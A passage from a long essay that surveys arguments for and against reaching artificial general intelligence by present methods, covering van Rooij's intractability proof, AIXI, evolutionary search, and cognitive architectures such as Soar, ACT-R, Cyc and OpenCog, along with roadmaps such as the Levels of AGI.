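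Part of his case concerns the hypothesis space, the set of functions a system could come to compute. A pocket calculator has only a few. A language model has an enormous number, one for each setting of its parameters, but its architecture, vocabulary and maximum context length limit the set. Training moves the model from one function in the set to another. Reasoning at run time changes only how the system draws answers from the function it has learned. If the right idea lies outside the set, more training won't reach it, and an engineer has to change the design.

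He also argues that observation alone can't reveal what causes what. Suppose two switches, X and Y, are each on half the time and match 90% of the time. X might control Y, or Y might control X. The records would look the same either way, so no amount of passive data would let an observer predict what happens when someone forces X on. Y would then be on 90% of the time if X controls Y, but 50% of the time if Y controls X.

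This is a standard result, but it limits passive learning more than it limits current systems. Agents trained by reinforcement learning act and observe the results, and pretraining text contains reports of many experiments.

The argument about hypothesis spaces has a similar weakness. A general-purpose computer has a fixed design, yet it can run any program that fits in its memory. A language model that writes and runs code can test hypotheses that its own network could not represent. Thomas accepts that external memory and new modules enlarge the space, but he objects that engineers have to add them. Developers have already added many of them, so the argument applies more to a network on its own than to the whole system around it. Thomas offers definitions and formal tools that a future theory might use, but he does not claim to have the missing theory.

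### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that building a human-like mind by machine learning would take an infeasible amount of computation, even if cognition is a form of computation.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can draw samples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and something a person might do in it. A string of n binary digits describes each situation. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a set limit K, for which

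Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that are human-like in situation s. The left side is the probability that the program picks a human-like behaviour in a randomly drawn situation. |B_s|/|B| is the probability of doing so by choosing at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must exceed that probability. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

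The standard is very low. If one of two behaviours is human-like and the required margin is 1/n², then for n = 100 the program only has to be right 50.01% of the time. Ingenia's method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Given a sample of binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Deciding is hard because a short program can produce labels that look random to anyone who doesn't know the program. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable,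 given a conjecture that most computer scientists believe.

The proof then works by contradiction:

1. Suppose some method M solves AI-by-Learning in a reasonable time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours.
3. Run M on the samples several times. Test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

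The answer will almost always be right. If a perfect program exists, M must find a program that beats chance in at least some of its runs, and if no short program beats chance, M can't find one. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy", impressive in casual tests but wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to broad abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building the mind in pieces wouldn't help, because a tractable way to make the pieces and join them would be a tractable way to make the whole.

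### Guerzhoy's objection

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the error is in the second step of the proof. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies the method to arbitrary data. The method could fail on the Perfect-vs-Chance problem and still work on human behaviour.

The same proof would rule out tasks that computers can clearly learn. Its mathematics uses no facts about people, so someone could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. The proof would then show that neural networks can't learn those labels. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell pictures of above-average brightness from darker ones.

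Real data is easier because it has structure. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities that some network designs exploit. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because the general class of such puzzles is, even though some puzzles in the class have a special form that makes them easy.

One way to repair the proof would be to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is hard for every method, including methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit it. Another would be to find a part of human behaviour that can't be learned. For instance, people can encrypt a message with a secret key, and no learner can predict the result without the key. But another person couldn't predict it either, so a learner that fails to do so isn't failing to be human-like in any interesting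 way.

Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. In their paper, they offer a partial defence: Ingenia's perfect data and low standard make her task easier than the real one, so the real task is at least as hard as hers. Guerzhoy answers that they also made her task harder by requiring the method to work on every distribution. He is right, and as it stands the theorem doesn't show that AGI by machine learning is infeasible. He doesn't claim to have proved that it is feasible.

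### AIXI, a theory that no computer can run

Other researchers deny that the theory is missing. Genewein and colleagues, who include Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, place AI systems on a scale of intelligence with "Universal AI" at its upper end, and consider this endpoint "theoretically well understood". The theory centres on AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. At step t it chooses the action

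a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{o_t,r_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m,r_m} (r_t + … + r_m) × Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The parts of the formula are as follows:

- a, o and r are the agent's action, its observation and its reward at each step, and m is the last step it plans for.
- q is a program for a universal computer U. Each program represents a world the agent might be in, because it takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards.
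- The last sum includes every program that reproduces everything the agent has experienced so far, followed by one possible future.
- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program ℓ(q) bits long. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the agent favours simple explanations.
- (r_t + … + r_m) is the total reward in that future.
- Each Σ over o and r adds up the futures that could follow an action, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose the best next action. "arg max" picks the action with the highest resulting total.

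Suppose only one step remains and only two programs fit the agent's experience, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets eight times the weight, so the agent gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. Under the shorter program, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. Under the longer one, left earns nothing and right earns 5. The expected rewards are 0.89 for left and 0.56 for right, so the agent goes left. If going right earned 10 under the longer program, its expected reward would be 1.11, and the agent would go right.

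AIXI is a partial answer to Deutsch. The formula covers every program, including ones that express explanations nobody has thought of, and it scores each by its length and its fit to past observations, without a list of correct answers. Deutsch would object that fitting observations isn't the same as explaining them. But a short program that predicts the results of new actions provides at least some of what an explanation does.

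No computer can evaluate the formula. To find the programs that match its experience, the agent would have to run them all, but some never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which. Hutter also described a computable version, limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most a set time, but its computing time doubles with each additional bit. At 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, there are about 10^30 programs. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a much rougher approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man.

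Chess is a useful comparison. The rule for perfect play has been clear for about a century: follow every line to the end of the game and choose a move that guarantees the best result. But there are far too many lines to follow, so programmers who knew the rule still had to work out how to approximate it. Strong chess programs needed other ingredients, such as ways to judge unfinished positions and ignore bad moves.

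AIXI helps AGI researchers in the same way. It shows that prediction and planning would be enough for an agent with unlimited computation. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for some choices of U, the agent can start out convinced that leaving a fixed routine leads to disaster, and so never try anything else. AIXI also doesn't identify the ingredients that engineers need, which are the shortcuts that make intelligence possible in a machine the size of a brain or a data centre.

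Large language models may already contain some of the ingredients of general intelligence. A good predictor can compress data, because it can give likely sequences short codes. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind found that Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed patches of images to 43% of their original size, while the standard image format PNG compressed them to 59%. The comparison left out the enormous size of the model. The result suggests that training on text produces a predictor with some generality, but not that the predictor is general enough for AGI.

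### Building without a theory

Engineers may be able to build general intelligence without a usable theory of it, as they did with the steam engine. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built an engine near Dudley to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The engine turned only about 1% of the energy in its coal into useful work.

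In the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's steam engine by varying the proportions of a test engine and measuring the results. James Watt, while repairing a model of Newcomen's engine, noticed that it wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder after every stroke, and in 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824, after steam had powered mines and factories for decades. He still believed, wrongly, that heat was a fluid that engines didn't use up.

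However, Newcomen could draw on experiments from the previous century, which had shown that the atmosphere exerts pressure and that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum. He also had a clear test of success, since a mine owner could see whether the water level was falling. AGI developers have plenty of partial knowledge too, but they disagree about what would count as success.

Evolution produced human intelligence through variation and selection, without any knowledge, which shows that an unguided process can find a sufficient set of ingredients. By Thomas's definitions, evolution creates knowledge but isn't intelligent, because the knowledge it creates isn't explanatory. If so, a process without explanations produced creatures that have them, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks people must understand general intelligence before they can build it.

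It is less clear how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that only intelligent creatures can ask how intelligence arose, so even if it evolved on just one planet in a trillion, everyone who asked would live on a planet where it had. Clever behaviour evolved separately in apes, crows and octopuses, which suggests that some of the steps towards human intelligence are easy, but it doesn't show how likely the last steps were.

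### Clune's search for the building blocks

Jeff Clune proposed imitating evolution on computers in his 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms. He thought most of the field was following a "manual" path, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then work out how to combine them. There might be hundreds of building blocks, and nobody knows which are necessary. Even 30 components, each either present or absent, allow about a billion combinations, and some may work only when several others are already in place.

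An AI-generating algorithm would search for the building blocks itself. Clune described three parts of the search:

- It searches for the architecture of the learning system.
- It searches for the learning algorithm, instead of relying on one that people designed.
- It generates the environments in which the system learns, so that new challenges keep appearing.

Clune and his colleagues demonstrated the third part on a small scale in 2019 with a system called POET. It created obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trained a walker on each. It kept new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and regularly tested whether a walker from one course could do better on another than the walker trained there. Some of the resulting walkers crossed courses that walkers trained from scratch on those courses could not. They had learned the skills they needed on other courses,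 which no designer had chosen as preparation.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Creative blocks* argued against Deutsch that creativity must be some form of search, guided by experience with similar problems. Even if so, sceptics doubt that developers know what to search for or could find it with a feasible amount of computation.

POET had an easy target because a program can measure how far a walker gets. Nobody has a comparable measure of general intelligence, and a search that optimises a poor one will find systems that score well on it, whether or not they are intelligent. Companies that hope to have AI systems find the missing ingredients face the same problem. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, but it had a whole planet in which intelligence could turn out to be useful.

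Simulating evolution might also require more computation than developers can obtain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that the nervous systems of all animals in evolutionary history had performed about 10^41 operations. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, or 200 trillion times fewer. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers would close this gap in a little over 14 years. But part of that growth comes from training neural networks more efficiently, and those gains may not carry over to simulated evolution. Cotra's figure also excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environments. Clune hoped that a well-designed search would need far less computation than evolution did, which is plausible because evolution was not a search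 for intelligence.

Van Rooij and colleagues add that anyone who calls a search's success inevitable must have a procedure that is sure to find the object, if it exists, in a realistic amount of time. Nobody has one for AGI. This argument doesn't depend on their disputed theorem, and it is a good reply to claims of inevitability. But a search for AGI might still succeed, since searches often succeed without a guarantee.

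### Impossible, or only unforeseeable

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most sweeping claim, that AGI is mathematically impossible on any computer. They think human intelligence comes from complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and they reject the universality principle that Deutsch relies on. They also argue that the world is non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages over past experience needn't hold in the future, so no model could cope with open-ended situations. But people cope with the same world, though imperfectly. An AGI would have to match their performance, which may not require an exact model of their brains or surroundings.

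The arguments would have very different consequences if they were sound.

| Argument | What it would rule out, if sound |
|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems | AGI on any computer, by any method |
| Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem | Learning human-level behaviour from human data, by any method |
| Thomas on fixed hypothesis spaces | AGI from a network whose design only engineers can change |
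| Thomas on cause and effect | AGI from passive observation without causal assumptions |
| Deutsch on specification | Writing an AGI to order before anyone has a theory of creativity |
| The lack of a theory to check lists and benchmarks | No method, only well-founded confidence that a method will succeed |

The first two would rule out AGI by present methods, at least where those methods learn from human behaviour. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) also claims that neural networks can't produce AGI at any scale, but argues on conceptual grounds and gives no proof. Thomas's arguments would rule out only some versions of present methods, because developers can add tools, memory and training through action.

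Deutsch is harder to place. In 2012 he compared building an AGI without understanding it to expecting skyscrapers to fly once they are tall enough. Taken literally, this would rule out present methods. But his argument about specification supports only the weaker conclusion that programmers can't write down in advance what an AGI should output. That doesn't rule out training a network, which requires no such specification, and human intelligence evolved without one.

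The lack of a theory is the hardest of these points to dispute, but it rules out the fewest possibilities. It is consistent with present methods reaching AGI in two years or never. Developers may learn whether their ingredients are sufficient only by building the system.

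## Whether an architecture or a roadmap counts as progress

Some researchers have published plans for general intelligence without waiting for a theory of it. Some of these plans are cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs of memories, processes and the links between them, meant to support all of cognition. Others are roadmaps, which list milestones on the way to AGI. An architecture can be as uninformative as a list of missing abilities if no evidence could show it to be wrong, although both kinds of plan appear to offer more than such a list.

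### Newell's complaint and McDermott's warning

The best-known argument for complete designs is Allen Newell's *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973). Newell, a founder of AI who also worked as a psychologist, was commenting on the papers at a psychology symposium. He admired them all but couldn't see how their results would fit together. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, and he added 24 either-or questions, such as whether people search their memories one item at a time or in parallel. He asked where psychology would be in thirty years, with another hundred phenomena and forty more questions. He expected the questions to keep accumulating, because the existing ones never seemed to get settled.

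Newell thought the problem was that people can do the same task by different methods. If a theory doesn't specify the control structure, his term for what decides which mental operation runs next, someone can always explain a result by proposing another method. He gave the example of Atkinson and Shiffrin's model of human memory, which described the memory stores in detail but left out the control structure, so each task needed a separate model.

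Newell suggested three remedies:

- Build complete models that actually perform the experimental task. A flow diagram doesn't qualify, because it leaves too much unspecified to do anything.
- Take one complex task, such as chess, and explain all of it. Donald Dansereau had come close with mental multiplication (17 × 638, for instance). He measured the speed of each mental step in separate small experiments and then used those figures to predict the time for the whole sum.
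- Build one program that performs many different tasks.

He was more optimistic about AI, which he thought had "the ingredients of accumulation", since new programs kept doing everything their predecessors did and more.

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made fun of programmers who named parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. Calling a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" doesn't make the loop understand anything. He suggested calling it something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood.

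He also mocked researchers who list the faults of version I of a program and then behave as though they had written version II, which discourages others from writing it. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, in a summary also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, reckoned that programmers were still doing this 33 years later.

The naming problem also remains. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, point out that "memory" in a language-model agent can mean a saved checkpoint, a log of events, a searchable store, the current context or a library of skills. These work quite differently. LeCun's unspecified "configurator" is open to the same complaint.

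### How Soar solves a small problem

Newell took up his own third remedy. As Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts, he worked on a general problem-solving architecture called Soar until his death in 1992. John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built it with him from the early 1980s. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* sets out their ambitions in a list of what general intelligence appears to require, including the ability to work on the full range of tasks, use the full range of problem-solving methods, act in real time and learn about the world.

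The Soar manual uses a toy problem in which blocks A, B and C lie on a table and the program must build a tower with A on B and B on C. With one change to the manual's program, Soar would solve it as follows:

1. Working memory holds the current situation as simple facts, such as "B1 is a block", "B1 is named A" and "B1 is on the table".
2. If-then rules compare their conditions with these facts. One rule proposes moving any clear block onto any other clear block, and it produces six possible moves, which Soar calls operators.
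3. Other rules can create preferences among the moves. The manual's program treats all six as equally good, so Soar picks one at random. If the programmer removes that rule, Soar has six candidates and no way to choose, which is an impasse.
4. Soar automatically creates a substate, a separate workspace in which the subgoal is to break the tie. Rules for looking ahead can try each move there without touching the real blocks. After B goes onto C, one more move finishes the tower. After B goes onto A, two more moves are necessary, and after any of the other four, three more.
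5. The substate returns the preference "B onto C is best". This resolves the impasse, so Soar deletes the workspace and makes the move.
6. A learning process called chunking traces which facts in the original situation led to that preference, and turns them into a new rule. In words, it might be: if the goal is x on y on z, and all three blocks are clear and on the table, prefer moving y onto z.

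The next time the situation comes up, Soar applies the new rule at once instead of reaching an impasse and reasoning slowly through it. A language model that works out the same answer at run time does not store such a rule in its parameters.

This is a real mechanism, and it passes McDermott's test. According to the manual, Soar would run the same way if the programmer called the blocks "chandeliers", because the names have no meaning to the architecture. But Soar can learn the new rule only because a programmer has already written rules for proposing moves, simulating their results and recognising a finished tower. Laird (2022) adds in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that chunking works only where reasoning in the substate would always give the same result, so Soar doesn't use it for choices based on numerical estimates of reward.

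### ACT-R and the Standard Model of the Mind

ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture, comes from the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues. It has the same broad layout as Soar, but Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that ACT-R's builders mainly want to model human behaviour, while Soar's want to build capable AI agents.

That difference affects the design. Soar's working memory can grow without limit. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of buffers that each hold one small bundle of facts, so a model often has to put intermediate results into long-term memory and fetch them back. ACT-R picks a single rule at each step, whereas many Soar rules fire together to propose, compare and carry out an operator. ACT-R also lacks Soar's automatic substates. These limits make it harder to program a robot in ACT-R, but easier to model how people forget.

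ACT-R's memory equations are precise enough to be wrong. Each stored fact has a base-level activation,

B = ln(Σ t_j^(−0.5))

where t_j is the number of seconds since the j-th time the fact was used. Leaving aside context and random noise, the time to recall it is F × e^(−B), where F is a constant. Suppose F is half a second. A fact used once, four seconds ago, has a sum of 0.5 and takes 1 second to recall. If the person had also used it sixteen seconds ago, the sum would be 0.75 and recall would take about 0.67 seconds. An experimenter can time people and check. The check is stricter if F comes from a different experiment, as in Dansereau's work, because a modeller who adjusts F to each new set of data can hide a poor theory.

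In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, an architect of ACT-R, published "A Standard Model of the Mind". Rosenbloom had by then built a third architecture, Sigma, and the paper set out what the three designs had in common. Researchers now usually call this shared model the Common Model of Cognition. It has five main parts: perception, motor control, working memory, procedural memory for skills, and declarative memory for facts and experiences. The parts run in parallel and communicate mostly through working memory. Procedural memory selects one action per cycle, and each cycle corresponds to about 50 milliseconds in humans. Planning and language come from long sequences of these cycles and have no modules of their own. Learning changes the contents of the memories but not how the parts are arranged.

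Agreement between rival builders has some value, and it is roughly the accumulation that Newell wanted. But the builders shared a tradition, much of it from Carnegie Mellon University, where Newell and Anderson both worked. Brain scans provided an outside check. In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues, who included the Common Model's three authors, analysed scans of about 200 people doing seven kinds of task. The model's pattern of connections fitted the brain activity better than the rival layouts they tried.

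That result supports the layout as a rough description of people, but it doesn't show that a machine with the same layout would be intelligent. The builders also left many questions unanswered. Laird reports that there is no consensus even on whether the basic unit of skill is one rule or a collection of rules.

### Where the architectures stopped

Cognitive architectures have a respectable practical record. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) mentions uses in robotics, military simulation and computer tutoring. In a 1997 American military exercise, a Soar program called TacAir-Soar flew about 700 simulated missions using more than 5,000 rules that programmers had written from experts' knowledge. According to Laird, people have built Soar agents for over 20 real robots, some agents have run nonstop for 30 days, and Soar still makes decisions in real time with millions of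 items in memory. One Soar agent, Rosie, learns games and household tasks from instructions in restricted English.

Laird also rated Soar against fifteen capabilities that he thinks a human-like agent needs. He gave it eight "yes" ratings, five "partial" and two "no". Newell had rated nine of the same items in 1990. In Laird's ratings three decades later, language and life in a social community rose from "no" to "partial". Learning fell from "yes" to "partial" because Laird applied a stricter standard. Soar agents don't learn new kinds of task from scratch, and the architecture has no general way to learn categories from what it perceives.

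The two "no" ratings were for a sense of self and for common sense. Laird wrote that after 40 years "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". One of his explanations is that builders show a capability on a few tasks and then treat it as universal. He admits that many of his "yes" ratings would be "partial" by a harsher standard. In any architecture, a learning component may really learn and still not learn nearly enough.

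He also left open whether Soar lacks common sense because nobody has given it the knowledge or because its memories and learning mechanisms couldn't handle that knowledge. Another project had already started from the assumption that knowledge was the missing ingredient.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He thought AI programs were brittle because they lacked facts too obvious for anyone to write in a book, such as that people stay dead or that a glass of water must be upright. His team would type these in, using a formal language that a program could reason with. Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading.

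In one of Lenat's examples, a user asks for pictures of happy people. One picture has the caption "a man watching his daughter learn to walk", which doesn't mention happiness. Cyc finds it by chaining together three rules: learning to walk is an achievement, parents love their children, and people are happy when someone they love achieves something. Cyc keeps contradictory facts apart by assigning them to different contexts, so Dracula can be a vampire in the novel even though vampires don't exist in the real world.

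In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, it eventually took about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Rules and assertions aren't quite the same unit, but the estimate was clearly far too low. Cyc was useful for tasks such as turning doctors' questions about patient records at the Cleveland Clinic into database searches, but it never reached the stage of learning mostly by reading. Outsiders have seen few systematic evaluations of it, and its owner, Cycorp, withdrew the free version in 2017.

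Some of these problems were visible by 1987. Drew McDermott had used papers and a textbook to promote a similar project, Patrick Hayes's plan to write down common sense in logic. But McDermott (1987) came, "with special pain", to mostly negative conclusions about its progress. He argued that much everyday reasoning isn't deduction, so a store of logical statements leaves out most of the thinking.

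Cyc's failure to become generally intelligent doesn't refute the idea that common sense is mainly a matter of knowledge. The facts might have been too few, the logic might have been the wrong form for them, or typing might have been a hopeless way to collect them. But one definite claim did fail, namely that a hand-built store of facts would reach a point where it could take over its own learning.

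### OpenCog, Hyperon and cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, launched OpenCog as an open-source project in 2008. His design connects different kinds of AI to one shared store of knowledge, the AtomSpace, a network whose nodes and links have numbers for how true and how important they are. One component reasons with uncertain statements, another evolves small programs and keeps those that work, and a third allocates attention among pieces of knowledge using a system modelled on an economy.

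Goertzel's central claim is "cognitive synergy", meaning that when one component gets stuck, the others can help it. Suppose the reasoner has a thousand possible next steps for opening a locked cupboard. The attention system can direct it to the few items that have recently been useful, such as keys. If no known rule fits, the program-learner can look for a pattern in past attempts and supply a new rule. Each component would get stuck alone because the number of possibilities grows too fast, and help from the others is supposed to keep that number manageable.

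A researcher could test for synergy by comparing the reasoner alone, the program-learner alone, and the two connected. If the reasoner solved 20 of 100 problems and the program-learner solved 30, the two could solve at most 50 without cooperating. If the connected system solved 70 with the same amount of computation, at least 20 of those problems would have required cooperation. A result of 45 would not be evidence of synergy.

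The published results fall well short of that. Early versions of the software controlled virtual dogs that learned tricks, such as fetching, from demonstration and reward, and researchers have applied separate components to genetic data and language. Goertzel defined synergy mathematically in 2017, but the definition doesn't show that the software has it.

The successor, OpenCog Hyperon, is a rebuilt version of the software based on the same idea. Goertzel and colleagues described it in 2023 and released an early version in 2024. Its programming language, MeTTa, stores programs in the same network as other knowledge, so a program can inspect and rewrite itself or other programs. The published work has mainly covered the language, faster ways to store and search the network, and small demonstrations of reasoning. It doesn't yet include a broad comparison of the whole system with its separate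 parts.

Goertzel, who also uses rival systems, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. He may well be right, but his criticism isn't evidence that synergy would produce that spark.

### Roadmaps without a road

Sam Adams, Goertzel, Joscha Bach and nine others wrote "Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence" (2012) after a workshop in Tennessee in 2009. They had hoped to produce a roadmap. They roughly agreed on the goal, a machine with the broad competence of a human adult, and on fourteen areas of competence, from perception and memory to social interaction and building things, but not on the order in which to build them. Each theory of intelligence implied its own milestones, and the group had no shared theory. A roboticist may want perception and movement first, believing everything else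 depends on them, while a researcher who works with logic may start with reading and reasoning and leave the body for later.

They therefore drew a landscape of test scenarios that researchers could approach in different ways, instead of a single roadmap. The scenarios included learning unfamiliar video games, doing what a preschool child does, going through school, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot enters a strange house and makes a cup of coffee. They specified only goals. ARC Prize's games without instructions resemble the video-game scenario, and Astra reached a high score on them with a model pretrained largely on text, an approach that the scenario neither recommended nor excluded.

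Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2023), is explicit about this. One of its six principles is to focus on what a system can do and not on how it does it. It rates performance in five steps above "no AI":

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults.
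- Virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1%.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

It rates narrow and general systems separately. In 2023 the protein-folding program AlphaFold was superhuman but narrow, while ChatGPT was general but only "emerging".

Fletcher and Khan credit the scheme for separating those two things and for treating AGI as a path, but object that it leaves open which tasks count. The choice of tasks can change a system's level even when the system stays the same. Suppose a system beats the median skilled adult on six of ten tasks, which makes it competent at most of them. If five tasks are added that depend on remembering last month's work, and it fails them all, it is competent at only six of fifteen and drops a level.

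DeepMind's 2026 framework, "Measuring Progress Toward AGI", partly fills that gap. It names ten cognitive faculties, including attention, learning, memory, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults, then report where the system falls in the human range for each faculty. Like the ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues, the framework measures abilities without identifying the mechanisms behind them. The field hasn't adopted any of these schemes as the standard, and the AGI Society concluded in September 2026 that no empirical test for AGI was generally accepted.

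OpenAI's five levels, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. The names describe what a system at each level would do, but not how to train one.

In October 2025 the company added target dates of September 2026 for its automated research intern and March 2028 for the full researcher. The dates commit the company to something, but the roadmap still describes a goal rather than a way to reach it, unless the automated researcher can itself find the missing methods.

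Soar, Cyc and OpenCog specify a good deal of method, but nobody has shown that their methods lead to AGI. Unlike most roadmaps, Sutton's Alberta Plan is mostly about method.

### Four tests

The complaints of Newell and McDermott suggest four tests of whether a design or roadmap adds to knowledge of the ingredients.

- Does the design run, without a person quietly doing the difficult part? Newell's flow diagrams failed this.
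- Does it make predictions that could fail? "Memory is important" could not. "Recall will take 0.67 seconds" could.
- Does removing a part do the predicted damage? If a program works just as well without its "understanding" module, McDermott was right about the module.
- Does later work build on it? Newell thought this was what AI had and psychology lacked.

Soar does well on the third test in the blocks problem. A programmer can switch off either chunking or substates and check the result. Without chunking, Soar should still build the tower but repeat the same search every time. Without substates, it should get stuck at the first tie.

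The second test is harder to score. Chunking fits the finding that people speed up quickly at first and then more slowly as they practise. But Newell and Rosenbloom developed the idea to explain that finding, so the fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of a new finding would have been.

The fourth test needs care because a new system can resemble an old one without deriving from it. Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for running language agents and 42 more specialised modern systems. They ignored matching names and compared what triggers each mechanism, what it changes and what it learns. Much of the overlap looked like independent invention. Modern agents recover from failures and some build up libraries of skills, but none in the collection had Soar's full sequence, in which a specific kind of impasse leads to an isolated substate and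 the solution is compiled into a rule. No one had yet independently repeated Fan and Lan's coding of the systems, and they don't claim that the old mechanism would help a modern agent.

Some work on language models draws directly on Soar. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* uses Soar as its main example in proposing how to organise agents around language models, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) has language models write rules for Soar, which could reduce how much knowledge people have to supply by hand. Cyc has had less influence on the design of later systems, though Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that language models could learn from it and work alongside it.

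| Test | Soar | Cyc | OpenCog | OpenAI's levels and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | Yes, on robots and in simulations | Yes, in specialised applications | Components and small demonstrations do; no general agent so far | There is no design to run |
| Predictions that could fail? | Some, about the effects of practice and of its own parts | Yes: learning mostly by reading by the mid-1990s, which failed | Yes: connected components should beat separate ones; no broad test published | Yes: OpenAI says it met the 2026 goal; 2028 is open |
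| Does removing a part do the predicted damage? | Yes for chunking and substates, within Soar | Little published evidence | The crucial test of synergy, and still missing | Doesn't apply |
| Does later work build on it? | Yes, though many similar mechanisms arose independently | A little | Mainly Hyperon, its own successor | It guides OpenAI's plans but supplies no mechanism |

OpenAI's entry for the 2026 goal should count for less than a full pass, because the company both set the goal and judged the result. "Levels of AGI" would score worse on predictions, because it sets no dates, but better on later work, because DeepMind's own 2026 framework continues it.

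Soar has the best record in the table, but its chief builder says that essential elements are missing. Both can be true because the four tests show only whether researchers have learned something from a design that others can check and use. They don't show whether its parts would suffice for AGI, and a good chess program would pass all four too.

### The defenders' reply

People who write architectures and roadmaps can answer that a shared plan is useful long before it could pass a test. The Common Model gives builders a common vocabulary, so a group working on declarative memory can compare its results with another group's without adopting that group's whole system. A roadmap can also give researchers common ways to measure their work. The 2012 landscape settled nothing about method, but it gave researchers with incompatible theories some of the same tasks to aim at. Despite his mockery,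 McDermott thought the field was right to be proud of exploring weird ideas, because he saw no other way to make progress.

Goertzel also argues that if a design relies on synergy between its components, a half-finished system may perform terribly even when the design is right. Suppose a system has ten components, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and its overall ability is the product of the ten. With every component at 0.5, the ability is about 0.001. At 0.7 it is about 0.03, and at 0.9 it is about 0.35. Someone who watched only the overall score would see almost no progress for most of the project and might cancel it just before it began to work well.

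OpenCog's design could be right and still score close to zero until its components work together. But a wrong design would also score close to zero for years, so the same argument could be used to excuse either. This is a reason to test smaller combinations of components, about which the theory still makes predictions. If ten components would make up for one another's weaknesses, two of them should already do so on problems that neither can solve alone, and researchers can test this without waiting for the other eight.

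## What happened to abilities once said to need a new idea

Critics of present methods have often named abilities that they said language models would not reach without a new idea. These claims are easier to test than a whole architecture, because anyone can check whether each new system still fails. If a later system succeeds, the critic may still have been right that the old methods were not enough, since developers may have added a new mechanism in the meantime.

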